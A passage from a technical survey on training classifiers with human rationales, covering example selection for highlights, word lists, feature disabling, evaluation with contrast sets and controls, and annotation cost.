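Joint training relies on the shared layers to apply what the model learns from marking words to predicting the label, but this isn't guaranteed. A joint model could mark "dull", leave "Tuesday" unmarked, and still use both words to predict the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the model may not make full use of what it learns from marking words, and cite a 2022 comparison by Pruthi and colleagues in which an attention penalty worked better than joint training.

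Extract-then-classify models prevent this by hiding unmarked words from the classifier. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the first such model for text, from 2016, which learned without human rationales. The extractor gave each word a probability of being evidence, and the program used those probabilities to choose at random which words to highlight. The classifier trained on the labels, and the extractor trained to pick words that helped the classifier. Since "dull" and "Tuesday" both give the right label, this training doesn't favor either word, and a human rationale is needed to choose between them.

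### Switching off learned features

Editing one weight is easy in a linear model. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did something similar with a neural network, by letting people switch off whole features that it had learned. Their networks turned each text into 30 numbers, each of which responded to certain sequences of two to four words, and then chose a label from those numbers. For each of the 30 features, the tool displayed a word cloud of the sequences that triggered it most strongly. Ten crowd workers said which label the cloud fitted, if any. If the majority disagreed with how the model used the feature, the researchers disabled it:

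label probabilities = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W holds their weights for each label, b is a constant for each label, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Q is a grid of ones the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Replacing a column of Q with zeros removes the corresponding feature. The program then retrains only W and b on the original data, so the remaining features can compensate for the removed one.

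On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the workers' votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to the names of people who posted often. F1 on posts from the same source fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on religious web pages it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. For sentiment in clothing reviews, workers rejected only six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which is common in positive reviews of children's clothes. Results on other kinds of reviews improved only a little.

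Gender bias was harder to reduce. In a classifier that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses, switching off about 11 features cut the gap in false negatives between men and women from 0.338 to 0.149. In a classifier for abusive language, the workers' votes made the bias worse. Many of its features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, so workers judged them relevant and left them on. The bias mostly fell after one annotator switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 out of 30, but this lowered F1 by four points.

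Similarly, a user could keep or disable a feature that responds to the phrase "dull Tuesday", but couldn't remove "Tuesday" and keep "dull". Larger models also have more features to check. BERT has 768 at the same point in the network, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest instead switching off its attention heads, the units that calculate its attention weights.

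## Choosing which examples need rationales, and how many

Correcting one machine rationale took about a minute in the XMD debugging tool, so few projects have time to do it for every training example. Active learning usually selects the examples whose outputs are least certain, which makes sense for labels. Suppose a classifier gives one unlabelled review a 51% chance of being positive and another a 98% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, the first label carries about one bit of information on average and the second only 0.14 bits.

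A classifier may be 98% sure that a review is positive because it mentions "Spielberg". If the review is positive, its label adds almost nothing, while correcting the rationale could fix a fault that affects every review naming him. Asking about uncertain examples will sometimes expose this fault too, for instance when "Spielberg" appears next to "dull" and the two words cancel out, but it will miss the fault in reviews where all the other evidence is also positive.

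Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call a related problem *narrative bias* in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*. They scattered 941 blue points on a plane and placed 100 red ones in 25 small clusters. After 140 rounds of querying the points it was least certain about, a classifier had mostly selected points near the red clusters it already classified well and ignored the other clusters. Someone who saw only those queries and their explanations would overestimate the classifier.

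To remedy this, Popordanoska and colleagues summarize the whole model as a list of if-then rules, usually 5 to 30, and let the person look for a wrong rule and supply a counterexample. On the same points, a simulated user found most of the red clusters. But a summary leaves things out, and if the rules can disagree with the model on 5% of cases, their proof guarantees only that an ideal teacher reduces the error to 10%. Reading rules is also more work than answering questions, so they suggest switching between the two.

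### Five selection rules

Joshi and colleagues tested several ways of choosing examples for rationales. They had about 6,900 labelled sentences from film reviews and used the human highlights for only 5%, 15% or 50% of them, or roughly 350, 1,040 and 3,460 sentences. All the sentences kept their labels, so the budget covered rationales alone. A model trained without rationales ranked the sentences once, by one of these rules:

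- **Random:** no ranking.
- **Lowest confidence:** the model gives the correct label a low probability.
- **Highest confidence:** the model gives the correct label a high probability.
- **Lowest importance:** even the top-scoring words in the machine rationale have low scores, so nothing stands out.
- **Highest importance:** the top-scoring words have high scores.

They then trained a model with an absolute-error penalty on input times gradient. Its average accuracy over three out-of-distribution datasets (Amazon products, Yelp restaurants and full-length film reviews) was 90.9% with no rationales and 94.0% with all of them.

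| Selection rule | 5% | 15% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Lowest confidence | 92.5% | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| Highest confidence | 92.0% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Lowest importance | 94.4% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| Highest importance | 91.4% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

Choosing examples by lowest importance did best overall, although choosing by highest confidence was marginally ahead at 50%. Lowest importance plausibly works because a scattered rationale means the model hasn't found clear evidence, so a highlight adds more information. Lowest confidence may do badly because a trained model tends to give the dataset's label a low probability when that label is wrong or the sentence is ambiguous, and a highlight supporting a doubtful label is poor guidance.

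Joshi and colleagues also tested models on film reviews that people had edited slightly to change their sentiment, counting how often a model got both the original and edited versions right. The lowest-importance rule scored highest at every budget. With rationales for 5% of examples, it scored 81.6%, compared with 73.9% for no rationales and 81.5% for all of them. But on synthetic tests of changes such as typos, negation and different names, no rule was consistently best, and only the model with all the rationales beat the one with none.

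A developer who compared the selection rules on held-out sentences from the training source could easily have rejected the best one, lowest importance. With 5% of the rationales, it came second from last at 92.6%, while random selection scored highest at 93.6%.

### What three runs can show

Each figure is an average of three training runs, and some of the runs differed widely. With lowest confidence at 50%, accuracy on Yelp averaged 77.7%, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. Two runs at about 93% and one at 47% would produce those numbers. That is a reason to be wary of the rule, but a single failed run isn't enough to estimate how much the rule usually lowers accuracy.

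The largest gain is also uncertain. On full film reviews, adding rationales to 5% of the examples, selected by lowest importance, gave a score of 96.5%, compared with 89.8% without rationales, but the runs without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The t-test that Joshi and colleagues use gives a p-value of about 0.12 for this difference, which is above their significance threshold of 0.05.

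The comparison with random selection is more convincing, because lowest-importance selection did better on all three datasets at all three budgets. These nine results aren't independent, since the same trained models produced the results on all three datasets. Each ranking also gave only one fixed set of sentences per budget, while random selection used three different sets, so the spreads for lowest-importance selection don't include chance variation in which sentences were selected.

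Oddly, training with rationales for 5% of the examples often worked better than training with 15% or 50%. Part of the reason may be how Joshi and colleagues built their training batches. At least a third of every batch had rationales, so at 5% the model saw those sentences nearly seven times as often as their share of the data. At 15% it saw them about twice as often, and at 50% the batches needed almost no adjustment. The budgets therefore differ in how often the model saw each highlighted sentence as well as in how many there were. This doesn't explain why using every rationale worked better than using half. The results suggest that a few hundred well-chosen rationales can do about as well as several thousand, but they are weak evidence that extra rationales do harm.

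### Scattered or concentrated explanations

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite rule in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*. They point out that neural networks learn simple cues first, so a model that relies on a spurious cue may have a very concentrated explanation. They tested this on classifiers for graphs, which are sets of connected nodes. The colors of some nodes revealed the label in training but not in testing. One task used synthetic graphs with two labels, and the other used handwritten digits converted to graphs.

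The table averages test accuracy over four network designs, each trained five times, with corrections for 100 synthetic graphs or 500 digits.

| Graphs chosen for correction | Synthetic graphs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Least certain label | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most scattered explanation | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most concentrated explanation | 59.3% | 28.3% |

Younesian and colleagues consider selecting the examples with the most concentrated explanations the most consistent rule, but it came first in only three of the eight combinations of task and design, and its averages were almost the same as those of random selection. The standard deviations reached 27 points. They also found that the rules hardly differed with large budgets, presumably because a large random sample already includes most of the useful examples.

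The two rules may suit different faults, though neither experiment tests this directly. A concentrated explanation is suspicious when something like a watermark reveals the label, but Joshi and colleagues' film reviews had no planted cue.

Other methods use both the label and the explanation to choose examples. *Learning to Select Like Humans* (2026) prioritizes medical images for which the label is uncertain and the model's attention misses the region an expert marked. It beat random sampling on three datasets with 570 chosen images. However, this mismatch can't be calculated until an expert has marked the image, which is the work that a selection rule should save. *XAL* (2023) avoids this by having the model write and score an explanation for each unlabelled text, then favoring texts it explains badly.

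Researchers can also select rationales after collecting them. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that human rationales vary in whether they contain enough information for the model to use. This is an argument for training only on those that do, but they are hard to identify. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), filtering highlights on cancer pathology reports by sufficiency improved overall performance, but results were inconsistent when training data were scarce, and performance fell for colon and thyroid cancers.

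### Using reasons to choose what to label

Rationales can also help choose which examples to label. Active Learning++, the feature-ranking method of Ghai and colleagues, starts from ten labelled census records and trains a committee of ten small classifiers on random subsets of them. In the standard approach, the annotator would next label the person whose income the classifiers disagree on most. In Active Learning++, the annotator also ranks the features by importance, and classifiers whose rankings are similar to the annotator's get more weight in the next choice.

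The measure of similarity is Kendall's tau, which is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the annotator ranks education, hours, age and a committee member ranks education, age, hours, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

Over 125 questions, the average F1 score was 0.594 with rankings and 0.568 without. The final classifier learned only from labels, so the gain came from asking better questions. Rankings saved more questions early on, when about 12 questions with rankings did as well as 26 without. This saves time only if labelling and ranking a record takes less than 2.2 times as long as labelling it alone, which can't be measured with a simulated annotator.

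Yao, Jindal and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labels*, use written explanations instead of rankings. Their task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each round goes like this:

1. Measure how similar each unlabelled sentence pair is to every explanation people have written so far, and take the average.
2. Sort the pairs by that average and pick some at equal intervals down the list, so that the selection covers the whole range.
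3. Ask a person for a label and an explanation for each one.
4. Train one model to write explanations and another to choose the label from the sentences and the written explanation.

The first round has no explanations to use, so the program compares the sentence pairs. Yao and colleagues simulated this 80 times on existing data, with 9,000 candidates each time. Accuracy reached about 55% with 180 annotated pairs and 72% with 450, compared with 33% for guessing. In every round after the first, the method was more accurate than random selection and than the same procedure using the sentences instead of the explanations. All the versions trained on explanations, so the advantage comes from how the examples were selected. But the simulation took equal numbers from each category, which a real project couldn't do before labelling the data.

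Yao and colleagues also replaced their explanation-writing model with FLAN-T5-XL, a larger language model that hadn't been trained on the newly collected explanations, and accuracy was much higher. This may be weak evidence about specialist tasks, because FLAN-T5-XL's training data included both of the datasets they tried.

### Word lists for the whole task

A word list applies one decision about a word to every example that contains it, so nobody has to choose which examples get rationales. Joshi and colleagues merged two published sentiment dictionaries into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, after dropping 136 on which the dictionaries disagreed. A program then marked every listed word in the training sentences as important and every other word as unimportant. The list covered at least one word in 93% of the sentences.

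The table compares this with human highlights on each sentence, using the same penalty as in the selection experiment. The last column gives the share of film reviews where the model got both the original and edited versions right.

| Rationales | Same source | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews | Original and edits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
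| Per-example highlights | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Word list | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 83.5% |

The list did as well as the highlights, and somewhat better on the edited reviews. It did worse on the synthetic tests, where only one of the models trained with it beat the model with no rationales. Joshi and colleagues suspect that lists sometimes make models do worse on harder examples that need knowledge specific to the dataset, which only per-example highlights can supply. Lists also ignore context, so a list might mark "masterpiece" in "hardly a masterpiece" and treat "hardly" as irrelevant.

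Sentiment is also an unusually easy case because sentiment dictionaries already existed, whereas for most tasks someone would have to compile one.

Lists of words to ignore need more care. For hate speech, Joshi and colleagues marked the names of social groups as unimportant and every other word as important. They measured bias by taking the gap between the false alarm rate for texts naming each group and the overall rate, then adding up these gaps. Order loss reduced this bias on all three datasets, by about half on the one the training data came from. The other four losses they tried increased it on all three. Those losses push the score of every unlisted word towards 1, including words like "the" and "of" that weren't meant to count as evidence. Order loss only requires the other words to score higher than the group names.

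### Running a pilot

No rule for selecting examples has done well enough to adopt without a trial. A pilot could start with 200 rationales, which would take a little over three hours to write at a minute each.

1. Set aside labelled out-of-distribution test data. With 500 examples and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so detecting small gains takes more.
2. Have someone check the machine rationales for 100 random training examples. If none needs correcting, the true rate is probably below 3%, and the money is better spent on something else. If 20 do, the rate is probably between 13% and 29%.
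3. Group the corrections by word. If a few words account for most of them, read some other examples that contain those words and try a word list.
4. If the faults are more varied, collect another 100 rationales for the examples with the lowest importance scores. If the random check showed the model leaning on one obvious cue, choose the most concentrated explanations instead.
5. Train models with no rationales, with 50 and 100 from each group, and with all 200. Keep the proportion of highlighted examples in each batch the same throughout.
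6. Plot out-of-distribution accuracy against the number of rationales, with a dot for every training run and a separate color for each way of choosing examples.

Ten runs per point are much better than three, and the extra runs take computing time rather than human time. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.0 points with three runs each and 1.1 with ten.

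A flat line at 200 rationales isn't conclusive, because the smallest budget in Joshi and colleagues' experiment was about 350. It makes sense to double the number to 400, plot again, and check a fresh random sample of the retrained model's rationales. It's reasonable to stop when two doublings in a row have gained less than the noise between runs and the fresh samples need few corrections. Stopping after one bad result is riskier. When Joshi and colleagues selected rationales at random, accuracy on full film reviews fell from 92.4% with 5% of the rationales to 86.2% with 15%, then rose to 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them.

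## Testing whether corrections improved the model

Suppose a team removes "Spielberg" from a classifier's rationales and retrains the classifier. The team needs five tests to find out whether the model improved and whether the corrections caused the improvement.

| Test | For the film-review model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source data | More reviews from the training archive | Damage to ordinary accuracy |
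| New datasets | Reviews of restaurants or products | Reliance on habits of the archive |
| Contrast set | A positive review of a Spielberg film, edited to be negative | Whether the output follows the words that changed |
| Functional tests | Template sentences with a negation, a typo or a different name | One specific weakness |
| Control | A model trained with highlights on random words | Whether it mattered which words people chose |

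Joshi and colleagues combined the first four in ER-Test. They score contrast sets by *consistency*, the share of originals for which the model labels the original and all its edits correctly. A model that always outputs "positive" is right on half the examples in a balanced set of pairs, but its consistency is zero. A model with 90% accuracy on both the originals and the edits could have a consistency anywhere from 80% to 90%.

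For functional tests, they rescale the failure rates to run from 0 to 1. Failure rates of 2%, 3% and 4% would become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a big gap on this scale can be a small difference in the original failure rates.

The control should replace the person's highlights in each example with the same number of randomly chosen words and keep everything else the same. Otherwise, the comparison also tests the effect of highlighting more or fewer words.

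### What same-source accuracy missed

Joshi and colleagues trained one model to judge sentiment and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*natural language inference*). They ran each of 18 combinations of highlighting method and loss three times. One highlighting method, UNIREX, trains a separate network to produce the highlights. The table shows accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference.

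| Highlights and loss | Sentiment, same source | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews | Inference, same source | Inference, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
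| UNIREX, squared error | 93.8 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 47.0 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

Joshi and colleagues report no significant same-source gain on either task. This may slightly understate the inference result, where the rise from 76.2 to 79.1 with order loss has a p-value of about 0.02 on their t-test, without correcting for the 18 combinations tested.

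The results varied far more on new datasets. Two of the sentiment models in the table each scored 94.1% on data from the training source, but on full film reviews one scored 95.5% and the other 74.7%.

Penalties on attention raised average scores on all four new datasets with every loss. Penalties on UNIREX highlights lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews with all six losses. Joshi and colleagues suspect this is because they trained UNIREX to produce highlights that look human, but didn't train it to make them faithful.

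Order loss with input times gradient gave the most mixed results. It lowered accuracy on all three new sentiment datasets, but scored best on the new inference dataset and best overall on the functional tests. On a contrast set for inference, it raised accuracy on the edited examples from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency, the share of sets in which the model got every example right, fell from 16.8% to 16.2%.

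Some penalties also did harm on other tasks. In *named entity recognition* (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text), a cross-entropy penalty cut same-source accuracy from 77.2% to 64.5%, while an absolute-error penalty raised it to 78.3%. In hate-speech detection, same-source accuracy stayed between 89.2% and 89.6% for every loss, so it did not reveal that all of them except order loss had increased bias against named groups. XMD's mixed results on hate speech were just as hard to predict from same-source accuracy.

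### More human-looking highlights, worse accuracy

A penalty on last-layer attention can make the retrained model's highlights look more like a person's while leaving most of its computation unchanged, so comparing highlights can't replace these tests. Ferreira and colleagues also tested strict penalties, which changed several kinds of machine rationale at once and so probably changed what the model relied on. The table gives F1 on new datasets, averaged over 15 runs.

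| Penalty | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary, on last-layer attention | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict, on attention rollout | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict, on input × gradient | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The penalties that made the model rely more on human-highlighted words lowered its scores on all four datasets, while the penalty that mostly changed the display raised them slightly. Much of that gain came from fewer very bad runs, so this penalty seems to have made training more dependable without making a typical model much better.

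Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to pick the best run without labels from the new source, but didn't find one. Neither same-source accuracy nor agreement with human highlights predicted a run's accuracy on new datasets, even when they measured agreement on those datasets.

These results come from one task and one pretrained model, and they don't rule out that a moderate increase in reliance on highlighted words would help. But they show that measuring agreement with human highlights can't replace testing the model on new data.

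### Training on the wrong highlights

If a penalty can help without changing the model's reasons much, the improvement may not come from the human highlights. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often guess the most common answer to a type of question without using the picture. The researchers used the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the common answers differ between training and test questions, so this guessing fails.

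The methods HINT and SCR train a model to respond more to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues tested each method with the regions people chose and again with wrong regions.

| Regions treated as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The opposite of the human choices | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random regions on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

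Ordinary training gave 40.1%, so all eight models improved on it by eight or nine points, regardless of which regions they had trained on.

Shrestha and colleagues think both methods work by making the model rely less on which answers are common. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to about 75% with human regions. On a second dataset, where the common answers stay the same between training and testing, test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also tried a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. When they applied it to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. They recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy, since a model that had learned to use the picture shouldn't get much worse at its training questions.

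Human-provided regions had some effect on what the models relied on. With them, about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions, and both shares were higher than with wrong regions. But this didn't make the answers more accurate.

A failed control can also mean that the highlights were bad. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests hide real benefits. Some test questions concern objects that are missing from the visual information the model receives, so directing the model to the right place cannot help. The training cues can also be wrong. On one dataset, selecting objects by position marked 5.4 per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked 2.6. These problems are a reason to check a sample of highlights by hand before concluding that highlights don't help.

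Some evidence suggests that the choice of highlighted words matters for text. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Kaushik and others that replaced words at random in the training texts. Replacing words inside the highlights lowered accuracy everywhere, while replacing words outside them often raised it on new datasets.

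Highlighting words from a fixed list is a tougher control than highlighting words at random. In ER-Test, models trained with highlights from a sentiment word list did about as well on new review datasets as models trained with human highlights. Human highlights may therefore not be worth paying for, even if they beat both random highlights and no highlights.

### Gains for sentiment, losses for inference

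Katakkar and colleagues trained sentiment models on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. They tried a joint model, which outputs a label and highlights together, and an extract-then-classify model. They started from two pretrained networks, BERT and ELECTRA, and the table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Test data | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extract | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extract |
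|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Edited film reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

Every model with rationales did better than its labels-only counterpart, by 2 to 6 points averaged over the five new datasets. The largest gains came from the extract-then-classify models on Amazon and Yelp, although these models did slightly worse on tweets. Their final classifier trains on short extracts instead of full-length reviews, and the shorter text, not human judgment, may account for part of their gain. A control with random extracts would show how much.

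Zaidan and colleagues' support vector machine gained even more. With labels alone, its accuracy on the new datasets averaged 51%, close to guessing, and rationales raised this to 65%. Adding more labels didn't help, and on all five new datasets, 300 reviews with rationales gave better results than 1,200 with labels alone.

Rationales on a quarter of the reviews gave most of the benefit. For the joint model starting from BERT, average accuracy on the new datasets was 80.5% with no rationales, 84.6% with rationales on 25% of the reviews and 82.7% with rationales on all of them. For ELECTRA, it was 76.8%, 79.8% and 80.1%. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that BERT did better with 25% than with the full set because 25% happened to balance the two losses well, and that more tuning would have helped the full set. They write in their introduction that both networks gained about 6 points on both Amazon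 and Yelp with 25%, but in their results BERT went from 86.8% to 86.9% on Yelp.

The same methods mostly failed on inference. The researchers used 6,318 sentence pairs where the second sentence either followed from or contradicted the first. The joint BERT model gained about 4 points on pairs that people had edited but lost about 2 on MNLI, a collection of pairs from many kinds of text. The joint ELECTRA model did worse on all five test sets. Its F1 on one part of MNLI fell from 86.5 to 81.9, below the 82.8 reached using labels alone on only 1,500 pairs. Extract-then-classify did even worse. With this method, ELECTRA's score on test pairs from the same source as its training data fell from 96.0 to 85.4.

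### Does vocabulary explain the difference?

Katakkar and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in each training set that were highlighted at least once. It was 21% for sentiment and 80% for inference. They argue that "amazing" is praise almost anywhere, so learning that it matters helps with other reviews. In inference, "dog" may be evidence that one sentence follows from the other in one pair and that the two contradict each other in the next, so highlighting it teaches the model little about new pairs.

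They also suggest that highlights could teach the model a bad shortcut. They measured the overlap between the two sentences in each pair by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sentences. "A dog drinks water" and "the dog drinks milk" share two of six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.33.

| Words counted | Second sentence follows | Sentences contradict |
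|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Highlighted words only | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Word overlap between the two sentences separates the two labels better in the highlights than in the full text. A model trained to focus on highlighted words may therefore learn that overlap means "follows". This rule fails when the second sentence repeats the first and adds "not".

The vocabulary explanation is plausible, but three things count against treating it as the whole story.

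The comparison between 21% and 80% isn't quite fair because film reviews are long and full of names and plot details that nobody would highlight, while the inference sentences are short. Counting words in equal amounts of text from each task would be a better test.

Second, the Amazon result counts against the idea that sentiment models gain because highlighted words keep their meaning. If that were the reason, models should gain most where the same words reappear with the same label. Averaged over the four neural models with rationales, the largest gain was on Amazon, at 8 points. But only 46% of the highlighted vocabulary appears in the Amazon reviews, and just 48% of those shared words are associated with the same label as in training, about what chance would give. Yelp fits the explanation, since 78% of the highlighted vocabulary appears there.

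Third, inference models can gain from rationales. In ER-Test, a penalty on input times gradient raised F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to as much as 55.3. Katakkar and colleagues also cite a study by Stacey and others that found gains from using rationales to guide attention, and suggest that the difference in method may explain why the results differ from their own. ER-Test's model had more room to improve because it started at 46 on a task with three labels, while Katakkar and colleagues' models started at 70 or above with two.

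The vocabulary count can't establish that inference rationales are useless, but it is easy to calculate and a team can use it as an early warning. If most words have already appeared in a highlight within the first 100 highlighted examples, the team should test the model on new data before collecting more rationales.

### Highlights that leave out too much

A person reads a highlight with the rest of the text in mind, so the highlight alone may not contain enough for a model to reach the right answer. Carton and colleagues give the example of a passage about the film company Legendary Entertainment, paired with the claim that it is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human highlight left out the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group, and the claim is much harder to reject without that statement.

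One study tested the highlights by showing a trained model only the highlighted words. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with the highlights alone, so the highlights were useful overall. But the model still got 26% of the examples wrong, and it had answered 27% of those correctly with the full text.

Removing words from the highlights did more harm than adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, highlights kept their advantage over the full text until they had lost about 40% of their words, while doubling their length with irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two datasets, for fact-checking and inference, highlights needed more than 90% of their words to keep that advantage.

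This is a problem for ordinary training on rationales, which treats a missed word and an extra word as equally bad. Carton and colleagues therefore penalized missed words more heavily, chose whole sentences instead of single words, and left unmarked words visible to the classifier but tagged as less important. The table shows accuracy for the best combination of these changes on each dataset.

| Dataset | Labels only | Ordinary rationale training | Best combination |
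|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Fact-checking | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Inference | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The gain on inference was not statistically significant. The reported results are also the best of 72 variants on the first two datasets and 36 on the third, so new runs might show smaller gains.

To address this, Carton and colleagues also tried training only on highlights from which the model could get the right answer. This made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because it left less data to learn from.

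Kamp and colleagues tested in November 2025 whether sufficiency, the drop in probability when the model sees only the highlighted words, could predict which datasets would benefit. They calculated it for the correct label, so a low score should mean the highlighted words are informative. Across six tasks, BERT tended to gain more where scores were lower, but the correlation of −0.49 was not significant (p = 0.33). The other three models had weak correlations or none.

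For single examples, they were surprised to find that high scores often went with correct outputs. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because a score above 0.5 requires the model to give the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text. If there are two labels, the model must therefore be right when the score is above 0.5 and wrong when it is below −0.5. This makes sufficiency a poor guide to which highlights are worth training on.

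The gains depended heavily on the model. One task was to recognize arguments about topics that weren't in the training data. An attention penalty raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79, almost level with its score on familiar topics. The same penalty lowered the average score of all three other models.

### When an explanation adds information

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2022) gives three possible reasons why thousands of explanations often fail to improve a language model. Researchers may not have found the right training method, the model may have learned the same knowledge in pretraining, or it could learn everything in the explanations from the labels.

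They then built an artificial task in which none of these applies. Each example is a list of 20 numbers. The first number identifies a rule, and the second determines which of the rule's two comparisons to use. Rule 3017, for instance, might be to compare how often 12 and 45 appear if the second number is 1, and how often 8 and 90 appear if it is 2. The label depends on which of the two appears more often. Each explanation states one rule in full. There were 500 rules and 5,000 training examples, so the model saw only ten examples of each rule.

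With labels alone, accuracy was about 62%, and ten times as many labels raised it to 87%. A model that could look up explanations from the training data reached more than 98%. But when there were few rules, and therefore many examples of each, labels alone did as well as explanations.

Hase and Bansal's third reason fits the sentiment results well if "everything" means everything needed to classify reviews from the training source. A pretrained model can learn that from labels, so highlights add little. But the labels don't show which cues will stop working on new datasets, so highlights could still help there.

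Some recent studies of language models found similar results using written reasons instead of human highlights. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that training on written rationales helped considerably on some difficult tasks, but less on easier ones, where it sometimes distracted the model. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to make models' explanations better match measurements of what had influenced their answers. The explanations improved without loss of accuracy, so here too a model's stated reasons could change while its performance stayed much the same.

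*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training them only on which answer people preferred made their reasons less like people's. Adding human reasons to the training raised agreement between the models' reasons and people's by 12.1% on data from the training source, but by only 1.4% on data from a new source, so agreement also needs to be tested on new data.

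Software can also supply the explanations. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies in which adding automatically generated explanations to the prompt improved the performance of instruction-tuned models such as Mistral-7B. A test of human rationales on such a model should include automatic ones as a control.

### Failure signs and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights look more human on one display but not on others | The penalty changed the display and little else | Delete the removed word from some reviews and see whether the outputs change; penalize a method that covers every layer |
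| Random highlights help as much as human ones | The penalty works whatever the highlights are, or the highlights are bad | Check 50 highlights by hand; if they are good, use a simpler penalty that needs none |
| A word list helps as much as human highlights | The useful words are the same throughout the task | Use the list and save the annotators' time |
| Training accuracy drops sharply while accuracy on new data rises | The model has forgotten which answers are common | Test on data where the common answers haven't changed |
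| Accuracy on edited examples rises but consistency doesn't | The model may be choosing one label more often | Count the errors for each label separately |
| New-source accuracy varies widely between runs | Some runs fail completely | Do at least ten runs and plot each one |
| The model gives wrong answers when it sees only the highlights | The highlights leave out necessary context | Ask for longer highlights, and let the model see the unmarked words |
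| Accuracy is steady but false alarms rise for some groups | The loss raises the importance of every unlisted word | Use order loss, or penalize only the listed words |
| Nothing changes on any test | The model had already learned what the highlights contain | Check whether the old rationales had real faults; if not, stop collecting corrections |

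## Comparing labels and rationales at equal annotation cost

Most of the gains described so far come from comparisons with a fixed number of training examples, as when Zaidan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% by adding highlights to 1,600 labelled film reviews. To find out whether more labels would have been a better use of the time, divide each gain by the hours it took. Highlights are the better buy when

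gain from highlights ÷ hours of highlighting > gain from labels ÷ hours of labelling

Both gains must come from the next batch of feedback, because the first hundred labels usually improve a model much more than the tenth hundred. By this rule, if highlighting one more example improves accuracy three times as much as labelling one more, highlighting is worthwhile as long as it takes less than three times as long.

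### The break-even price of a highlighted film review

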